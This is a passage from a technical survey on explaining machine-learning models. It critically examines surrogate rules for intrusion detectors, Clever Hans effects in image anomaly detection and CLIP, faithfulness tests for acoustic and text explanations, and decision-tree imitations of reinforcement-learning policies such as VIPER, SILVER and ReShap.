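| Detector | Fidelity: CIC-IDS2017 | Fidelity: CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Fidelity: TON-IoT | Robustness: CIC-IDS2017 | Robustness: CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | Robustness: TON-IoT | Correctness: CIC-IDS2017 | Correctness: TON-IoT |
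|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.9835 | 0.9954 | 0.9996 | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.9488 | 0.9992 |
| Variational autoencoder | 0.9620 | 0.8962 | 0.9995 | 0.9993 | 0.9985 | 1.00 | 0.9633 | 0.9992 |
| One-class SVM | 0.9275 | 0.9929 | 0.9511 | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 0.9330 | 0.9499 |
| Isolation forest | 1.00 | 0.9947 | 1.00 | 0.9949 | 0.9291 | 0.9890 | 0.9933 | 0.9933 |

The rules had higher fidelity than five earlier methods in every case. A decision tree trained on isolation forest's scores for normal traffic caught no attacks in any of the collections. Another tree method, which also queried the detector on newly generated inputs, reached fidelities of 0.97, 0.95 and 0.63 for isolation forest. Such queries also appear to matter in the new method. Removing boundary exploration lowered its fidelity on TON-IoT from 0.98 to 0.06, whereas removing only the tree lowered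 it by less than one percentage point.

The fidelity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because attacks, usually the rare class, make up most of these test sets. On TON-IoT, one of the earlier methods produced rules that flagged nothing and agreed with the one-class SVM on 4.89% of records. The detector must have flagged the other 95.11%, so a rule set that flagged everything would have had a fidelity of 0.9511, the same as the new rules. The same calculation for CIC-IDS2017 gives 0.9275, which also matches the reported figure.

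Li and colleagues report that the new rules cleared 98.8% of the normal records in TON-IoT and all of them in CIC-IDS2017, so the rules evidently don't flag everything. They also report that the one-class SVM's rules for CIC-IDS2017 caught every attack. But perfect results on both kinds of record would imply a correctness of 1, not 0.933, so the figures for that detector are inconsistent. For the variational autoencoder on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the rules cleared only 82.7% of normal records, which would overwhelm an operator with false alarms.

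Box-shaped rules also suit some detectors better than others. The earlier autoencoder, which copied two correlated features as their average, reproduces (2, 2) and (−2, −2) perfectly, but any single box that contains both points also contains (2, −2), which has a very large error. Many small boxes can approximate the diagonal band of normal inputs, but they make the rule set harder to read.

### Predicting clusters from the features that defined them

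A study of British diets shows that a surrogate's accuracy is weak evidence that its labels are meaningful. In *An Explainable Unsupervised-to-Supervised Machine Learning Framework for Dietary Pattern Discovery*, Yu and Chiu (2026) described 2,146 adults by 25 features, such as sugar and fibre per 1,000 kilocalories. They divided the adults into four groups using k-means, which assigns each person to the nearest of $k$ centres. They then trained a classifier to predict each person's group from the same features. Logistic regression achieved an average F1 of 0.963 on held-out people.

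Yu and Chiu regard the success of a linear model as informative about the clusters, but k-means makes it almost inevitable. A person belongs to centre $a$ rather than centre $b$ when

$$\lVert x-a\rVert^2 < \lVert x-b\rVert^2 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2(b-a)\cdot x < \lVert b\rVert^2-\lVert a\rVert^2$$

The squared terms in $x$ cancel, so the boundary between any two groups is linear, whatever the data look like. If people's sugar intake were spread evenly from 0 to 100, k-means with two centres would divide them near 50. A classifier could then predict the groups almost perfectly, even though the people don't form two distinct kinds of eater.

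Other measures better indicate whether the groups are real. The silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are compact and well separated, was only 0.072. When Yu and Chiu resampled the data, the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance, was 0.676. Clustering on the nutrients alone gave an index of 0.438 against the original grouping, and clustering on the food groups alone gave 0.244.

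Yu and Chiu acknowledge the circularity and don't claim to predict health or objectively true dietary categories, but they describe the classifier's performance as evidence that the clusters are reproducible. That performance shows that a simple formula can reproduce the assignments once the centres are fixed, so the classifier's SHAP values are a reasonable guide to what drives those assignments. It doesn't show whether another sample would produce the same centres, because data from the held-out people had already been used to determine them.

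### WAND: a detector that supplies its own explanation

All these surrogates aim to match a detector's outputs, which *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls external fidelity. One alternative is to read the explanation from the detector's own calculation. Diop designed the WAND detector for this purpose in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026).

WAND projects every record onto 1,024 random directions and one direction along each feature. On each direction, it measures the record's distance from the median, in units of the typical distance, and subtracts the largest distance expected by chance. The directions where the result is positive are the record's witnesses, and the record's score is a weighted sum of these excesses. A second component handles data that form separate clusters.

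If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.9, the record (1.5, −1.5) is 2.2 typical distances from the median on either feature alone, well below the limit of about 3.9 for 1,000 records. But it is 9.9 typical distances from the median along the direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which measures the difference between the features. That direction is a witness, and it shows that the record does not follow the usual relation between the features.

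To obtain an attribution for each feature $j$, Diop combines the witnesses:

$$a_j = \sum_k \gamma_k\,|u_{k,j}|\,|x_j - m_j|$$

Here $\gamma_k$ is direction $k$'s contribution to the record's score, $u_{k,j}$ is that direction's component for feature $j$, and $m_j$ is the feature's median. This step loses some of the information in the witness. The record (3, 0) stands out equally along the same direction, but feature 2 gets an attribution of zero because its value equals the median. Shapley values with a reference of 0 had the same problem. The formula also ignores signs, so it credits a feature that pulls the record back towards the median as if it pushed the record away.

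Diop found that WAND detected anomalies about as well as the best existing detectors on 47 public datasets, and tested faithfulness on 33 of them. The test involved setting the features with the highest attributions to their medians and measuring how fast WAND's score fell, then restoring them and measuring how fast it recovered. The combined result can range from −1 to 1. SHAP and LIME were also used to explain WAND's score. The table also includes tests on synthetic anomalies with known responsible features, for which a result of 0.5 is chance level.

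| Explanation | Faithfulness, real data | Finding shifted features | Finding features in a broken relation | Extra detector queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAND's witnesses | 0.629 | 0.977 | 0.660 | 0 |
| WAND's gradients | 0.595 | 0.993 | 0.680 | 0 |
| SHAP | 0.515 | 0.887 | 0.632 | 9,745 |
| LIME | 0.337 | 0.585 | 0.504 | 600 |

The saving in queries is large and hard to dispute. The advantage in faithfulness is less certain, because Diop designed the detector, the explanations and the comparison. WAND's attributions use the median as their reference, and the faithfulness test uses it as the replacement value, which favours explanations built around the median. Diop tried no other replacement. The lead over SHAP was small on broken relations, where witnesses ought to help most.

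An explanation read from a detector's internals is not necessarily faithful either. Diop also scored each feature by how often isolation forest split on it along a record's path, giving early splits more weight. This method scored 0.031 on the faithfulness test, barely better than random. Diop notes that this is the simplest way to read an isolation forest and that the comparison did not include more elaborate methods.

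## Factory inspection: an accurate explanation of a detector that uses the wrong evidence

Factories photograph their products and use anomaly detectors to pick out the damaged ones. MVTec-AD, a public dataset for this task, covers 15 categories, including bottles, pills and wood. The training images show only intact products, while the test images also show defective ones, with an outline around each defect. Researchers can therefore compare an explanation with the location of the damage.

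A detector can do well on such a test for the wrong reasons. Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended gestures. Most known examples involve classifiers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect in models trained without task labels. The figures below are from the 2024 preprint, though BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where most of them work, reports that *Nature Machine Intelligence* has since published the study.

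### Scoring an image by its distance from normal ones

D2Neighbors, the detector they examined most closely, stores the normal images and compares each new image with them pixel by pixel. Its anomaly score is

$$o(x) = -\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{-\gamma d_j}\Big), \qquad d_j = \lVert x-u_j\rVert^2$$

where $u_1, \dots, u_N$ are the normal images and $d_j$ is the sum of the squared pixel differences from image $j$. The formula is a soft minimum. With a very large $\gamma$ only the nearest image matters, and with a very small one the score is the average distance. Kauffmann and colleagues set $\gamma$ so that the weight was spread over about a quarter of the training images.

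This simple detector achieved F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher on bottles, capsules, pills, toothbrushes and wood. The researchers analysed only these five categories, so their results apply to categories where the detector appeared to work.

### Dividing the score among pixels

They explained the scores with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards from a model's output. At each step, it divides each neuron's share of the output among that neuron's inputs, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a neuron's value of 6 is the sum of contributions of 4 and 2, those inputs get two thirds and one third of the neuron's share.

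For D2Neighbors there are two steps. The first divides the score among the training images, giving the nearest ones the most, and the second divides each image's share among the pixels:

$$R_j = \frac{e^{-\gamma d_j}}{\sum_m e^{-\gamma d_m}}\,o(x), \qquad R_i = \sum_j \frac{(x_i-u_{ji})^2}{d_j}\,R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share of training image $j$ and $R_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. The attributions add up to the score, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

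LRP decomposes the model's own formula, whereas LIME fits a surrogate to altered copies of the input. LRP therefore avoids the risk of a poor fit, but it needs access to the model's internals, and the decomposition still involves choices. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) derives a separate rule for each type of layer, and one of these rules has an adjustable setting for how strongly it favors positive contributions.

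When D2Neighbors has a single training image, each pixel's attribution is its squared difference from the corresponding pixel in that image. This is also the pixel's Shapley value when the training image supplies the reference values.

### From pixels to frequencies

The pixel maps mostly highlighted the real defects, but a noticeable part of the score came from the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a virtual layer that converts the image into another form and immediately back. The two conversions cancel, so the detector's output doesn't change, but LRP can stop between them and divide the score among the components of the new form.

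They used the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies carry differences between neighbouring pixels. If $v_k$ is the pattern for frequency $k$, the squared distance splits exactly:

$$\lVert x-u_j\rVert^2 = \sum_k \big(v_k^{\top}(x-u_j)\big)^2$$

In an image of two pixels, for example, the low frequency is what the pixels have in common, and the high frequency is the contrast between them.

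| Difference from the training image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Low frequency | High frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| (3, −1) | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

Both rows have a total of 10 and identical pixel attributions. But blurring both images by averaging their pixels would reduce the distance to 8 in the first row and 2 in the second. You can predict this difference from the frequency attributions but not from the pixel map.

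On the MVTec images, the true defects appeared mostly at middle frequencies. At high frequencies, D2Neighbors responded to the edges of bottles, the print on capsules, specks on pills, the grain of wood and individual toothbrush bristles, none of which usually indicates damage.

### Testing the explanation by resizing the images

If the detector relies on high frequencies, removing them should change its decisions. Kauffmann and colleagues tested this by changing the software that shrinks the photographs to 224 × 224 pixels. The original method, nearest-neighbour interpolation, keeps some pixels and discards the rest, which leaves a rough image. The new one adds antialiasing, which smooths the transitions between pixels. They left the detector's training images unchanged.

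The new images were better, but the detector's average F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80 and the share of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had lowered the anomaly scores.

For example, suppose normal images score about 100, of which 60 comes from fine noise, a defect adds 20, and the alarm threshold is 110. Half of that 60 comes from noise in the new image and half from noise in the training images, so smoothing the new image lowers it to 30. A defective image then scores 90 and passes inspection, although the defect still adds 20. A threshold of 80 would catch it, because normal images now score about 70. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from an outdated threshold rather than a lost ability to recognise defects, and we can't separate the two using F1 alone.

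The test was a simulation, but a factory could easily make such a change in a routine software update. The test also checks the explanation without using the defect outlines.

### Is the detector or the data at fault?

Kauffmann and colleagues blame the detector's structure more than the data. The frequency formula supports this view because it weights every frequency equally, whatever the training images contain. Additional normal images would provide closer matches, but none would reproduce the random noise in a new image. A classifier could learn from labelled defects to ignore that noise, but D2Neighbors has no weights to adjust.

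They also tried other exponents in the distance. If a defect changes 100 pixels by 1 and noise changes 10,000 pixels by 0.1, the absolute differences sum to 100 for the defect and 1,000 for the noise. Squared differences sum to 100 for each, and fourth powers sum to 100 for the defect and 1 for the noise. Higher exponents should therefore make the detector more robust to such noise.

The table gives F1 scores for three exponents and for PatchCore, a more advanced detector that compares small patches using features from a pre-trained network. The last column gives the scores after the researchers' repair, which was to blur every image, both for training and afterwards.

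| Detector | Original resizing | New resizing | New resizing, capsules only | New resizing, other four categories | New resizing, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute differences | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Squared differences | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Fourth powers | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The averages rise with the exponent as predicted, but the capsules account for the whole difference. On the other four categories, the three versions do about equally well. The capsules fit the argument about exponents especially well because their defects are small and they lie on a rough surface that fills the image with fine noise.

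The blur worked for all four detectors, and it also helps settle whether the high frequencies were the wrong evidence. PatchCore's F1 on toothbrushes fell from 0.89 to 0.64 with the new resizing, possibly because smoothing weakened the thin, bent bristles that were the defects. But with the blur, PatchCore scored 0.98 on the same images, so it could recognise the defects from coarser evidence.

The repair doesn't show whether the problem came from the detector's structure or the data, since a blur adds a filter to the detector but also removes noise from the data. The 2020 study provides better evidence. Kauffmann and colleagues applied three kinds of detector to the same images and found that each went wrong differently. One, based on kernel density estimation, in effect measured the distance from the average image, so the grain of a plank outweighed the small holes that were the actual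 defect. An autoencoder copied a large contamination in the middle of a bottle better than some harmless details near the edge, so most of its reconstruction error came from the edge.

The 2024 study also found the effect in general-purpose image encoders, which turn images into vectors for other models to use. BiLRP, an extension of LRP, divides the similarity between two images' vectors among pairs of image parts. It showed that CLIP, an encoder that learns to match images with captions, relied on a text logo in the corner when comparing two images of garbage trucks. Adding that logo to every test image lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing CLIP's most text-sensitive features restored accuracy to 85.0%.

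A medical version of CLIP relied on annotations printed on chest X-rays. A COVID-19 classifier built on it had a balanced accuracy of 88.6%, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 negative images (40%) from the more varied of two sources.

Two other encoders, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the truck instead of the logo. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the encoders' training methods, which is plausible because text in an image helps to match it with a caption. But SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn from images alone, while CLIP learned from captioned images on the internet, so the encoders differ in training data as well as method.

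### Why a good heatmap can misdescribe the detector

Researchers often judge a heatmap by how well it matches the outlined defect. This measures localisation, which can differ greatly from faithfulness, as D2Neighbors shows. In the earlier example, a defective image scored 120. Suppose the defect's 20 points come from 100 pixels at 0.2 each, and the other 100 points come from 10,000 pixels at 0.01 each. The 100 brightest pixels in an accurate heatmap then match the defect exactly and are 20 times brighter than the rest. The heatmap would pass any test that compares only the brightest pixels with the outline, and an inspector would conclude that the detector had found the damage, even though five sixths of the score comes from pixels outside the defect.

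A heatmap that put all 120 points on the defect would do even better at localisation, but it would be false. It would imply that retouching the defect would lower the score to 0, when the score would fall only to 100. It also would not show that smoothing the background could make the detector miss the defect.

In 2020, Kauffmann and colleagues used localisation to find faults in detectors. Their Clever Hans score is detection accuracy, measured by the AUC, minus the similarity between the heatmap and the outlined defect, both as percentages. On wood, the kernel density detector had an AUC of 94.7 and a Clever Hans score of 62.6, which implies a similarity of 32.1. A combined detector that averaged the three detectors' outputs had a lower AUC than the best of the three but a smaller Clever Hans effect.

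This use of localisation assumes that the heatmap describes the detector correctly. Researchers who test explanation methods often assume instead that the detector uses the right evidence, and blame the heatmap for any mismatch. Tritscher, Krause and Hotho (2023), in *Feature relevance XAI in anomaly detection*, point out that the detector may be at fault. Kauffmann and colleagues had found that their detector used spurious evidence, so Tritscher and colleagues chose a different one for their MVTec tests. A mismatch alone can't show whether the detector or the explanation is wrong. Finding out requires changing the input and checking whether the detector responds as the explanation implies.

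### Testing both properties on a wood planer

Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection*, measured localisation and faithfulness separately. They converted 7,562 ten-second recordings of an industrial wood planer into spectrograms, which are images of how loud each frequency is over time. Some test recordings contained broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards, and 46 of these were annotated with the intervals when the fault was clearly audible.

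They compared a standard autoencoder with a masked one that has the same architecture. To train the masked one, they hid 30% of each spectrogram in small patches and had it reconstruct the hidden parts from the rest. Over five training runs, the standard version had an average AUC of 0.885 and the masked version 0.864, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

They applied six attribution methods to both models. The simplest was the error map, which shows the reconstruction error at each point of the spectrogram. The others, including integrated gradients, used gradients of the total error. To measure localisation, they added up each map over all frequencies, kept only the highest peaks, and computed an F-score for how well those peaks matched the annotated seconds. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the highlighted parts of the input with the model's own reconstruction and ran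 the model again:

$$FF = \max\Big(1 - \frac{\text{error after replacement}}{\text{error before replacement}},\ 0\Big)$$

If the replacement lowers the error from 10 to 4, for instance, the score is 0.6.

For every method, the masked autoencoder's explanations scored higher on both measures than the standard model's. Its best F-score was 0.63, from a saliency map, while the standard model's best was 0.55, from an error map. The masked model's error map was the most faithful explanation. The methods ranked differently on the two measures. Saliency maps and a smoothed variant located faults well, while integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP were more faithful but less precise.

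However, the faithfulness test favours the error map, much as some removal tests for classifiers favour methods that resemble them. The map highlights the points where input and reconstruction differ most, and the test replaces those points with the reconstruction, so the error must fall unless the new input changes the reconstruction much. Setting negative values to 0 also hides cases where the replacement raises the error, as sometimes happened when Antwarg and colleagues replaced features.

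The comparison between the two autoencoders is also hard to interpret. If one model's error is concentrated in a few moments, replacing those moments removes a larger share of its error, even if the other model's explanations are equally accurate.

Elrashid and colleagues tried two versions of the replacement. One replaces every highlighted time frame, while the other replaces only whole seconds that overlap an annotated fault, so its faithfulness score also partly measures localisation. An equivalent of this second test for D2Neighbors would alter only the damaged area, so it could not reveal that the detector relies on the background.

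### Good detection without good localisation

*Detect, Explain, Interpret* (Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate detectors also identify the affected measurements. Its benchmark, SHAD, contains 215 recordings of a data storage system, each about 18 hours long with 171 metrics. The experimenters deliberately caused disk, server and software failures and labelled the metrics of the components they targeted.

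The researchers compared 18 detectors, selected three of the best, and ranked the metrics by their contribution to each detector's anomaly score. All three detected anomalies well but were almost no better than random at ranking the labelled metrics first. The detectors did worst on disk failures, which affected between 4 and 12 metrics on average. They did best on simultaneous software failures, which affected about 140 metrics, but a metric picked at random would be correct 82% of the time for those failures.

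These results show that an engineer can't rely on a good detector to identify the broken part, but the contributions may still describe the detectors accurately. A failed disk can disturb metrics elsewhere in the system, and a detector that responds to those disturbances would do badly on this test even if its contributions were exact.

### When "faithful" means true of the image

Some recent detectors explain their verdicts in words, such as "there is a scratch at the top left of the bottle". *AnomalyJev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small language model that extracts three claims from these explanations: whether there is a defect, what type it is, and where it is on a 3 × 3 grid. A fixed rule then compares the claims with the dataset's labels. For a defective image, an explanation gets a faithfulness score of 0 if its verdict is wrong. If its verdict is right, it gets 1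 when it makes no false claim about type or location, 0.5 when one of two such claims is false, and 0.25 when both are.

These scores had rank correlations of 0.94 with two experts' ratings of 440 explanations. An explanation that states only the correct verdict gets full marks, even if it is vague. AnomalyGPT, a model built for this task, ranked first of 11 models largely because its template answers rarely contained details that could be wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore report a separate score for completeness.

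Under their definition, an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the image, even if it misstates what the model reacted to. A model could raise an alarm because of the wood grain and get full marks for an explanation that describes a real hole in the plank. An explanation that correctly identified the grain as the cause would lose marks for giving the wrong location.

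## Game-playing agents: decision trees that imitate a learned policy

A game-playing agent's moves help determine what it faces next, whereas a detector's output for one photograph doesn't change the next photograph. This makes a surrogate for the agent harder to test. A small decision tree can copy most of an agent's moves and still play badly, or copy barely half of them and play well.

### States, actions and values

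Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, which may be negative. Its policy $\pi$ is the rule it uses to choose actions, and its return is the total reward it collects over an episode, such as one game. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards if the agent follows its policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return if it first takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy after that.

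*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) uses the example of a car that follows road signs. The sign at the first junction points right and gives the distance as 10 miles. The sign at the second points left and gives 2 miles. Each turn costs 1 and reaching the destination earns 10, so the state value is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction is also worth 8, because it leads to the destination by another route of the same length. Turning right at the second is worth −1, because it takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

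The simplest way to build a surrogate for a policy is to record the agent's states and actions, then train a classifier to predict each action from the state's features. Researchers call this behavioural cloning.

### How small errors compound

Suppose a tree matches the agent in 99% of recorded states and its errors are spread at random. The chance that it plays a 200-step game without disagreeing with the agent is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. In the other 87% of games, it makes at least one move that the agent wouldn't have made. That move can lead to a state that the agent never visits, so the training data contain nothing like it. For example, if a tree turned left at the car's first junction, it would next reach a junction that isn't in the record.

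How much this matters depends on whether the tree can recover. If every error leaves it in familiar territory, it makes about 2 errors in 200 steps. If it never chooses correctly again after its first error, the expected number of wrong steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{200}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big) \approx 114$$

Both trees have 99% agreement on the agent's recorded states, so that score can't tell them apart.

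### DAgger: asking the agent about the surrogate's states

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Fit a first surrogate to the agent's recorded states and actions.
2. Let the surrogate play, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the agent which action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier examples and fit a new surrogate.
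5. Repeat, and keep the surrogate that performs best.

The agent still supplies every label, but the states to be labelled now come from the surrogate's own play. When the tree makes a mistake, it therefore gets examples of how the agent would recover. Ross and his co-authors proved that the loss from plain copying can grow with the square of the number of steps, whereas with DAgger it grows only linearly, provided that a single wrong action does limited damage.

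DAgger was designed to train good controllers by imitation, and it has a drawback when used for explanation. Because it adds states from the surrogate's games to the comparison inputs, a small tree may use some of its few branches on situations the agent never gets into, and so describe the agent's ordinary play less accurately.

### VIPER: weighting states by the cost of a mistake

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama adapted DAgger to decision trees in 2018, in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. A small tree can't be right everywhere, so their method, VIPER, concentrates on states where a mistake would be expensive. It samples the training states in proportion to the weight

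$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

which is the difference between following the policy and taking the worst available action. For the car, the weight is 8 − 8 = 0 at the first junction and 9 − (−1) = 10 at the second. VIPER would therefore ignore the first junction and use the tree's branches to get the second one right.

The weight can overstate the harm of a mistake when there are more than two actions. A state with action values of 10, 9.9 and 0 gets a weight of 10, even if the tree only ever confuses the first two actions, which loses just 0.1 in value. But this crude weight doesn't depend on what the tree does, so any standard tree-fitting algorithm can use it.

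Bastani and his co-authors reported that their method produced smaller trees than DAgger did. On a version of the Atari game Pong that supplied object positions instead of pixels, their tree scored as well as the neural network it imitated. They also proved that one tree never loses at a simplified Pong and that another keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. These guarantees don't extend to the networks, which may act differently from the trees in the states that matter to the proof.

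### Agreement and return

VIPER deliberately accepts some disagreement with the agent in exchange for better play. This leaves two standards by which to judge a surrogate policy $\hat\pi$. One is agreement, the share of states in a set $S$ where it chooses the agent's action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi(s)\}$$

The other is $J(\hat\pi)$, the average return when the surrogate plays. A standard identity shows how the two are related:

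$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_t \big(Q(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t)) - V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

The average is over games that the surrogate plays, but $Q$ and $V$ are the agent's values. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, every step where the surrogate agrees with the agent contributes zero. A disagreement contributes zero if the two actions are equally good, a loss if the surrogate's action is worse, and a gain if it is better.

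Agreement weights every disagreement equally. If one tree for the car errs only at the first of the two junctions and another errs only at the second, both have 50% agreement. The first tree can still earn 8 if it handles the unfamiliar route, but the second earns −2.

### SILVER: a tree that outplayed its agent

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025. It uses Shapley values to choose the states from which a surrogate learns. They designed it for simple tasks with two actions. Qian and Zhao extended it to two Atari games, MsPacman with 9 actions and RoadRunner with 18, in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2026). They trained agents with three common algorithms: DQN, which estimates the value of each action and takes the highest-valued one; and PPO and A2C, which learn action probabilities. They followed this procedure for each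 agent.

1. Compress the screen into 16 numbers with a neural network.
2. Record 1,000 games and compute the Shapley values of the 16 features in the recorded states.
3. Group the states by their Shapley values, into as many clusters as there are actions.
4. For each pair of clusters, find the state closest to midway between the two centres.
5. Ask the agent for its action in each of these boundary states, and fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the answers.

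Nine clusters make 36 pairs and eighteen make 153, so each surrogate learned from only 36 or 153 states. The method also assumes that each cluster represents one action, but the clustering step doesn't use the actions. For the PPO agent in MsPacman, the clusters evidently don't match the nine actions. The first ten boundary states Qian and Zhao list come from ten different pairs of clusters, yet the agent chose action 6 or 7 in all of them.

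A surrogate's agreement with the agent did not reliably predict its return. A logistic regression fitted to the PPO agent in MsPacman agreed with it in 82.9% of states but played noticeably worse, while a tree fitted to the DQN agent in RoadRunner agreed with it in only 54.7% of states and slightly outperformed it. The logistic regression presumably made its errors in states where a wrong move sharply lowers the return. The tree's disagreements may have been harmless or may have corrected the agent's mistakes, but we can't tell which from the two scores.

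A surrogate that plays better than the agent can still explain the agent poorly. An engineer could deploy the RoadRunner tree in the agent's place, as Rudin recommends, and the tree would then describe its own decisions exactly. But it chooses a different action from the DQN agent in 45.3% of states. Suppose an agent habitually jumps for no reason and loses points each time. A tree without that habit would score higher, but it would hide the fault from a developer looking for it.

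A high return for the tree shows that a few simple rules are enough to play this well, but not that the agent plays by those rules, since two players can reach the same score in different ways.

### Equally good actions and random choices

Low agreement isn't conclusive either. Suppose a game's fire button has no effect, so "left" and "left with fire" are the same move under two names. A surrogate that always swapped the names would have 0% agreement and play identically. An analyst can avoid this by merging actions that have the same effect.

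A broader remedy is to count a disagreement only if it lowers the action value by more than some tolerance. But the action values usually come from a trained network and may be wrong, and actions with equal value can still differ in ways people care about. For example, the car earns 8 by either route but drives down different streets.

Agreement is misleading when the agent chooses at random. If an agent in some state goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time, a perfect copy that makes its own random choices matches the agent's move with probability $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. A surrogate that always goes left matches it with probability 0.6, so it scores higher than the perfect copy. Comparing the action probabilities avoids this problem, because the perfect copy then has no error.

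Comparing returns can reveal differences between a surrogate and its agent that agreement misses. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that picks each move with probability one third can't be exploited. A surrogate that always plays rock agrees with this agent one time in three, as often as a perfect copy would, but it loses every round once an opponent notices and plays paper.

### ReShap: learning from every recorded state

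*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary states. It runs each agent for 1,000 episodes and fits the surrogates to every state the agent visited, labelled with the action the agent took. It still computes Shapley values, but only to describe which features mattered, so the surrogates come from ordinary behavioural cloning. Unlike DAgger, ReShap doesn't have the agent label states that the surrogate reaches. The baseline was SILVER on the pole-balancing task, where the two performed similarly. The experiments don't compare ReShap with DAgger or VIPER.

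Qian and colleagues tested it on the same two Atari games and on LunarLander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it softly. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the agent's.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MsPacman | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| MsPacman | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
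| RoadRunner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| RoadRunner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| LunarLander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| LunarLander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| LunarLander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because it treats the action numbers as quantities. In LunarLander, action 1 fires the left engine, action 2 the main engine and action 3 the right engine. If the agent fires the left engine in half of a group of similar states and the right engine in the other half, the regression predicts the average, 2, and fires the main engine, which the agent never does in those states.

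The percentages are hard to compare across agents because LunarLander returns can be negative. A crash that scores −300 is −150% of a return of 200 but −1,500% of a return of 20. Qian and colleagues describe the DQN agent as one of the weaker ones, so its 198.4% may reflect the agent's own low return.

The two standards also conflict for that agent. The tree agreed with it in 78.0% of states and the logistic regression in 73.0%, yet the tree earned less than half the agent's return and the logistic regression nearly twice as much. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable if the goal is a readable controller, but the tree is closer to the DQN agent's behaviour and so more useful for understanding it, although it is wrong in more than a fifth of states.

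The A2C agents in the two Atari games are missing from the table because each took the same action in every recorded state. The MsPacman agent took action 8 in all 173,506 states, and the RoadRunner agent took action 4 in all 278,159. A tree with a single leaf agrees perfectly with either agent. As with a detector that rarely flags anything, an agreement score means little unless it is compared with the score of a surrogate that always gives the most common answer.

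### What people could read from the trees

LunarLander's features are physical quantities, so its trees are easy to interpret. One path through the PPO agent's tree fires the main engine when the craft is descending faster than 0.1 and isn't rotating anticlockwise faster than 0.02. In the Atari games, the features are the 16 numbers from the neural network. A typical rule tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but nobody knows what feature 13 represents. Qian and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

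The published trees were cut to three levels for legibility, but the returns and agreement scores were measured on the full trees. The short trees may not play as well or agree with the learned policy as often.

Qian and colleagues tested whether people understood the surrogates by showing 50 participants a tree for the PPO agent in MsPacman and the feature values of four states. The participants had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their answers and response times, then asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5.

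This tests whether people can follow a short list of comparisons. The correct answer was the tree's action, not the agent's, so a tree unrelated to the agent could do just as well. The trust ratings measure plausibility for the same reason.

The questions also don't seem to fit the ReShap tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, mostly in the thousands, whereas the ReShap tree starts by testing feature 13 against 0.81. The worked example of the earlier SILVER tree uses features 2, 4 and 12, with thresholds in the thousands, and the values in one of the four questions lead to action 7 in that tree. The participants may therefore have judged the SILVER tree, which learned from 36 boundary states, in which case the study did not test ReShap's own surrogates.

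### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

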